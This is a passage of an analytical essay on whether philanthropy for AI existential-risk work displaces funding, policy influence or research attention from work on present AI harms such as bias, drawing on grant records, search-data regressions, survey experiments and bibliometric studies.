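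The main risk in estimating funding for AI harms work is adding the joint pledges together. The resulting total of $700 million could count some grants twice, and it would mix promised money with past spending, since Devex reported in 2023 that the first ten foundations had invested $200 million "so far". Contributions to the European AI & Society Fund may also overlap with its partners' other AI grants, but the fund is too small to change the ratio much.

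### Ratios and confidence

A ratio above 1 means the existential-risk side has more money. The 2026 field estimate assumes AI harms funding stays at its 2025 level.

| Measure | Ratio | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety's budget to Data & Society's spending | About 1 | Medium; Data & Society also works on other technologies |
| Center for AI Safety's budget to DAIR's spending | 2 to 4 | Medium; DAIR's accounts may miss half a year of payroll |
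| Center for AI Safety's budget to AJL's known income | 9 to 12 | Low; AJL publishes no accounts |
| Redwood's latest grant to DAIR's 2025 grants, annualized | 24 | Medium; DAIR has undisclosed donors |
| Resolution's grant to DAIR's founding money | 43, or 29 without the conditional part | High for approved amounts, low for yearly amounts |
| Median Open Philanthropy AI safety grant to AJL's median grant | About 1 | Medium; covers grants through 2024 |
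| Coefficient's 2025 grants to Humanity AI's yearly average | 3.5 to 4 | Medium; compares grants with a pledge |
| Coefficient's expected 2026 grants to Humanity AI's yearly average | 10 | Medium; compares a forecast with a pledge |
| Coefficient's expected 2026 grants to Humanity AI's published grants | 56, or 9 if other founders matched MacArthur | Low; most aligned grants are unpublished |
| Whole fields, philanthropy in 2025 | 9 to 19, or 4 to 9 with generous allowance for missing donors | Low; no published AI harms total |
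| Whole fields, philanthropy in 2026 | About 25 to 65 | Very low; rests on forecasts |

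## Whether existential-risk funding takes money or influence from work on present harms

A large gap in funding does not by itself show that one side's money hurts the other. Critics of existential-risk funding make three complaints, often together, and each needs different evidence:

- Existential risk takes money and attention that would otherwise have gone to present harms (displacement).
- Existential-risk donors have too much influence over AI policy and research, even if AI harms organizations lose no money.
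- Donors as a whole divide their money wrongly between the two causes, however the division came about.

In October 2023, Joy Buolamwini said that ranking hypothetical existential harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". Timnit Gebru's 2022 Wired essay, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, combines a claim about displacement with one about influence. According to bradleclerc's summary, she described money flowing from technology billionaires through effective altruist institutions to AI laboratories, and saw ideology behind it.

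A 2024 paper by Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres is the most relevant to how funds are divided. According to Silva's *Whose Safety?* (2026), they trace the pursuit of artificial general intelligence to a group of overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, and connect these to early twentieth-century eugenics. Gebru said in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that eugenics was her main interest in writing the paper. If they are right, the donors' priorities reflect a mistaken idea of whose lives matter, and better estimates of risk would not correct those priorities.

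### Grunewald's test of displacement

Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance and places himself closer to the existential-risk side, noticed in 2023 that people asserted or denied displacement without checking whether it was happening. Public interest in existential risk had jumped that spring, after the release of GPT-4, the open letter calling for a pause and the statement on extinction risk. Grunewald used five kinds of evidence to look for signs that present harms had lost ground since then.

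Grunewald found little sign that concern about existential risk had taken policy influence from work on present harms. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and Buolamwini herself called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress had introduced bipartisan bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference. Britain's AI Safety Summit was contrary evidence, since three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. Grunewald gave this less weight because an international meeting has reason to concentrate on global dangers, and the organizers had said that other bodies were better placed to handle bias and misinformation.

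His statistical test used Google searches from January 2022 onward. He assumed that general interest in AI affects both interest in existential risk and interest in each present-harms topic, and asked whether existential risk has a further effect of its own. In linear form the model is:

interest in topic = β × interest in existential risk + γ × general interest in AI + other influences

A negative β means existential risk draws searches away from the topic. Grunewald measured everything in standard deviations so that topics of very different popularity can be compared on one scale. An effect of 0.3 would move a topic from its 50th percentile of interest to about its 62nd. The table gives eight of his 14 results and the simple change in searches after spring 2023.

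| Search topic | Estimated effect (β) | 95 percent interval | Change after spring 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emily M. Bender, linguist and AI critic | +0.4 | 0.20 to 0.59 | −0.1 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | 0.06 to 0.49 | +0.3 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to 0.39 | +0.5 |
| Timnit Gebru | +0.2 | −0.04 to 0.37 | +0.1 |
| AI Now Institute | 0.0 | −0.13 to 0.29 | +0.9 |
| Joy Buolamwini | −0.1 | −0.24 to 0.13 | +0.3 |
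| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |

Ten of the 14 intervals include zero. Grunewald named copyright as the only topic that may have lost out, and he considered the evidence weak because people search for the word for many reasons unrelated to AI. But the interval for "AI ethics" is also entirely below zero, so the results are a little less favorable to his conclusion than he suggested.

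The model also makes the strong assumption that the "other influences" on a topic are unrelated to those on existential risk. A single news event could easily violate this assumption by raising both. Grunewald called the evidence weak for this reason. As a check, he ran the model on five well-known people who work on AI safety, and it showed the expected increase for four and a small decrease for the fifth.

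The Twitter follower counts of AI ethics advocates grew at least as fast during and after the spring as before, with sudden jumps for Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan. Journalists writing about extinction often call a critic for comment, which would explain this. The counts show that critics gained an audience, but not whether they kept their funding.

Grunewald listed grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations to three AI harms organizations: AJL, DAIR and AI for the People. Ford renewed its support for AJL and DAIR in August 2023, after the surge of interest in existential risk. MacArthur gave AI for the People $350,000 over two years, up from a two-year grant of $200,000 in 2021.

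Grunewald's last piece of evidence was a comparison with environmentalism. Defenders of existential-risk work sometimes point out that nobody accuses climate campaigners of distracting from the loss of birds or fish. Grunewald doubted that this helps them, because few environmentalists care only about nearer harms, and those few do complain that climate change takes all the attention. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, and its share of deaths has fallen in rich countries but not in the poorest ones. This is consistent with climate change drawing attention away from air pollution in some places but not others, so the comparison supports neither side.

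### What later grants add

Ford's August 2023 grants came less than three months after the statement on extinction risk. A foundation can take that long to process a renewal, and both AJL and DAIR were existing grantees, so Ford may have decided on the grants before the statement. MacArthur's 2023 grants have no published month and may predate the spring. Grunewald conceded that the grants could rule out only an immediate collapse in funding. If trustees slowly lost interest in present harms, the effect would not appear until the next renewal, in 2025 or later.

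Some of those renewals have now happened. The table gives the annualized amount of each foundation's general grants to DAIR and AJL.

| Foundation and recipient | 2021 grant | 2023 grant | Latest grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford to DAIR | $400,000 | $550,000 | $714,000 (2025) |
| MacArthur to DAIR | $500,000 | $491,000 | $436,000 (2025) |
| Ford to AJL | $114,000 | $443,000 | $355,000 (2025) |
| MacArthur to AJL | Not confirmed | $250,000 | $250,000 (2026) |
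| Total | At least $1,014,000 | $1,734,000 | $1,755,000 |

These foundations gave DAIR and AJL almost the same totals at the latest renewal as in 2023, a slight fall after inflation, while existential-risk funding grew several-fold. If the two causes competed directly for the foundations' money, DAIR and AJL should have lost much more.

Not every entry is a new decision, however. MacArthur's 2025 grant to DAIR looks like the remainder of a 2023 commitment. Its $250,000 grant to AJL in 2025, which the table omits, probably has the same origin, because Grunewald recorded a two-year grant of $500,000 in 2023, whereas MacArthur's records now show a one-year grant of $250,000. The clearest new decisions are Ford's three grants in 2025 and MacArthur's grant to AJL in 2026. Ford's general grant to DAIR has since run out, so Ford's decision on whether to renew it will be a better test than any so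 far.

Steady grants don't rule out displacement. AI became far more prominent after 2023, and without the interest in existential risk, Ford and MacArthur might have increased their support instead of holding it level. Records of established grantees also omit any group that never found a first donor. But ten foundations announced their $200 million pledge on the opening day of Britain's AI Safety Summit, so attention to extreme risks may have helped raise money for work on present harms.

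### Whether people can worry about both

The best evidence on attention comes from experiments by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 10,800 people, mostly in the United States, for three studies. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The catastrophic headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about bias, misinformation or job losses. Every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

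One result is consistent with displacement. In the second study, the catastrophic headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The larger third study found no such drop. Hoes and Gilardi are right to call the evidence inconsistent, but the experiments measured opinions soon after people read a few headlines, so they cannot show how months of coverage affect a foundation's board or a Senate committee.

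*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open the effects on funding and regulators' priorities. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in treating the same finding as proof that the displacement claim is false.

Talk of extinction may also engage the public too little to draw much attention away from present harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. It argues that extinction has failed to produce lasting public engagement, while unemployment, mental health and damaged relationships raise concern about AI. Campaigners on existential risk therefore have a practical reason to talk about present harms.

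*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) is a philosophical analysis that breaks the distraction argument into premises. One premise is that talk of existential risk increases investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, and turns companies and politicians toward future dangers. Another is that these effects draw attention away from present harms. The paper finds both largely unsupported. For example, ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the growth in AI investment than warnings about extinction.

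Their paper adds less independent evidence than it seems to, because it cites Grunewald for its main empirical points. Co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. The paper does accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, a regulator worried about bias might require companies to clean their training data, which a regulator worried about a hostile superintelligence might consider useless.

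### Funded fellows in Washington

Existential-risk funders can gain influence over policy without taking money from work on present harms. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had three main allies on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. According to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), all three had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose committee had unveiled plans to license AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Others worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security and for two congressional committees that were helping to develop AI rules.

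The Horizon Institute for Public Service ran the fellowships. Horizon trains people with a technical background and helps them find placements of one or two years, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I*. Open Philanthropy was Horizon's first funder and had earlier offered placements itself, according to Coefficient Giving's *Technology Policy Fellowship*. That program has closed.

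The critics Politico cited feared that the fellows would steer Congress toward long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict technology companies now. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest because fellows could help write laws in which their funder had a stake. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Horizon replied that the program does not pursue particular policy goals or screen applicants for ideology. The practice is legal under a 1970 law that lets nonprofits pay people who work temporarily in government.

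Horizon's reply addresses only part of the objection. A program can shape an office's priorities without choosing fellows for their opinions, because a senator with an adviser on AI and biotechnology will probably hear more about engineered viruses than about biased hiring software. The reporting shows that fellows had access, but nobody has pointed to a bill that a fellow steered away from present harms. A proper test would compare offices that had fellows with similar offices that did not.

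The fellowships were also cheap. If each cost $150,000 a year, a dozen would cost $1.8 million. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, according to Lazzaro. Ford or MacArthur could easily fund as many fellows with expertise in civil rights or labor law. Any advantage existential-risk donors gained in Congress came more from funding fellowships early than from having more money.

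### Laws and company rules since 2023

Legislation since then provides evidence for both sides. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues take this as evidence that concern about existential risk does not distract from present harms. In 2025 both California and New York adopted laws on catastrophic risk, which Silva cites as signs that policy has moved away from harms to the public. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's executive order, which had covered both present harms and dangerous AI capabilities. This was a clear loss for federal policy on present harms, but it resulted from a change of government rather than from existential-risk funding.

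Silva's stronger evidence concerns the safety frameworks in which AI companies set out when they will restrict a model. These focus on biological and other weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most have no threshold for discrimination, so a model that worked badly for Black users in hiring or housing would not trigger any safeguard. Nvidia's and Cohere's are exceptions. Existential-risk researchers promoted such frameworks, which reflect their priorities. Companies also have other rules, though, and civil rights law already covers discrimination in hiring and housing. The omission would matter more if governments treated the frameworks as a complete list of what companies must prevent.

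A quarrel between the two sides may mostly help their common opponents. bradleclerc points to Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the venture capital firm a16z, which set out to raise $125 million to oppose AI regulation. That target is more than twice the middle estimates of annual funding for AI harms work.

### Influence over research

Roytburg and Miller found two research communities of almost equal size, with 2,874 papers purely on safety and 2,959 purely on ethics between 2020 and 2025. They also found that the communities were further apart than would be expected by chance. A chain of at most five co-author links connected 16.9 percent of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were shuffled at random.

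They also emphasize how few people connect the fields. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics, and removing 100 leading authors reduces that figure to zero. The drop is less alarming than it sounds, because it also occurred in both of their randomized networks. Any network that depends on a few prolific authors would behave in much the same way.

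Roytburg and Miller blame the separation partly on separate funding, but they did not collect data on who paid for the papers. bradleclerc suggests how funding could have this effect: a researcher who wanted to use interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to find racial bias might seem too concerned with justice to Coefficient and too technical to Humanity AI. He also argues that each side's criticism of the other serves as an appeal to its own donors. The example is plausible but hypothetical, and it would show a failure on both sides rather than one side taking money or influence from the other.

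Silva's study, which is about the same size, used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract, and identified 6,408 on safety or ethics. Safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5 to 6.4 percent of all papers. They overtook ethics papers, which grew from 318 to 1,213 and roughly kept their share. Safety's share therefore grew at the expense of general machine-learning research rather than ethics. Papers focused on race also kept their share of ethics research, but more than half of them appeared at three small ethics conferences, where few safety researchers publish.

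Silva attributes the rise of safety research to political and financial influence but, like Roytburg and Miller, traces no grants. Only 28 of the study's 2,182 safety papers dealt with controlling AI systems, deceptive AI, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Most were on interpretability, finding ways to make models misbehave, or training them to follow human intentions. AI companies need that work for their products, so much of the growth might have happened without Coefficient. The study's definitions also put most research on bias in language models in the ethics category, although Silva checked the findings on race with measures that do not depend on those categories.

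### How to divide the money

The division of funds could be wrong even if existential-risk funding takes neither money nor influence from work on present harms. Coefficient Giving argued in October 2025 that existential-risk work was still short of money. It noted that philanthropy for reducing climate risk came to about $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, roughly 20 times its estimate for AI safety in 2024.

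That comparison is hard to reconcile with other figures. A ratio of 20 implies that AI safety received $450 million to $750 million in 2024, yet Coefficient, the largest funder by far, committed only $168 million. The comparison may have used a broad definition of AI safety. It is also out of date, since the same climate figures are only 5 to 8 times the roughly $1.8 billion expected for AI safety in 2026.

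A comparison with climate would also support giving more to AI harms organizations. The middle estimates of AI harms funding are $27 million to $58 million a year, and climate philanthropy is about 150 to 550 times as large. Such a comparison shows that a field is small but gives no reason to prefer it to another small field. To justify preferring existential-risk work, Coefficient needs the premise that AI could cause a catastrophe and that grants can make one less likely.

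An extra $1 million adds about 2 to 4 percent to AI harms funding but less than 0.06 percent to existential-risk funding at its 2026 level. By Coefficient's own method, if the two problems were equally tractable, existential risk would have to be about 30 to 70 times as important for the money to do more good there. Someone who sees a 1 percent chance that AI kills all eight billion people, or 80 million expected deaths, will think it is easily that important, but someone who puts the chance at one in a billion, or eight expected deaths, will not.

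Coefficient offers some evidence for its premise. In a survey it cites, specialists and skilled forecasters estimated that AI matching top virologists on certain laboratory problems would make a human-caused epidemic five times as likely in a given year by 2028. Within months, the leading models had some of those abilities. This makes the danger less speculative than it was in 2015, but an epidemic is far less severe than extinction, and the fivefold figure is an untested judgment.

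The case for funding work on present harms starts from damage that researchers have already measured. Silva lists facial analysis that fails more often on darker-skinned women, a health algorithm that referred too few Black patients for extra care, and language models that are biased against African American dialect. A funder can identify the victims and check whether a remedy worked. But to conclude that such work deserves more of the money, a funder needs a further premise. It could be that existential risk is negligible, or that nobody can estimate it well enough to act on it. It could also be a principle of justice, that people whom a system is wronging now have a claim that possible future victims do not.

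Much public argument assumes one of these premises without defending it. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that called for serious discussion of "actual risks", which assumes that existential risk is not one. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute argued in the other direction, saying that all other issues "cease to even matter" once everyone is dead. That is true of extinction itself, but it doesn't establish how likely extinction is or how much a grant would reduce that likelihood.

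Gebru and Torres's history does not establish the probability either, because an idea with ugly origins can still contain a correct prediction. Their argument has more force against the values donors use to compare outcomes, especially if those values treat harm to one group as minor because humanity survives it. But a donor can want to prevent the deaths of everyone now alive without holding any of the ideologies they describe.

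Experts do not agree on which AI dangers matter most. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 of them to choose, from a list of 24 risks, the three that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by only 26.8 percent, followed by concentration of power (23.5 percent) and disinformation (22.1 percent). Random choices would have given each risk 12.5 percent. The leading concerns include both present and catastrophic dangers, which is a reason for donors as a group to fund both, though the results don't show how to divide the money.

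Grunewald concluded that people should argue about the size of the risks instead of about distraction, because agreement on the risks would end the dispute. Agreement would end most of it, but two people who both put the chance of extinction at 1 percent could still disagree about whether preventing it comes before stopping discrimination today.

### Whether the donors would have funded the other cause

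Whether existential-risk funding takes money from work on present harms depends mainly on what donors would have done otherwise. If Coefficient had been less worried about AI, it would more likely have spent its AI money on pandemics, global health or farm animals than on DAIR. AI's share of its budget has nearly doubled since 2024, so its other causes are the most likely to have received less as a result. Ford and MacArthur have long supported civil rights and social justice, and there is little reason to think they would have moved DAIR's grants to existential risk.

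The two fields are more likely to compete for money from funders committed to neither. The US National Science Foundation put $15 million into the AI safety program that Open Philanthropy supported. It is unknown whether any of that public money would otherwise have gone to work on present harms, but this is the clearest known case in which existential-risk funding could have redirected another funder's budget.

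More money is at stake in the new AI fortunes. Many Anthropic employees have pledged shares without publicly naming a recipient, and AI harms organizations could lose any who are undecided between the two causes to existential-risk groups.
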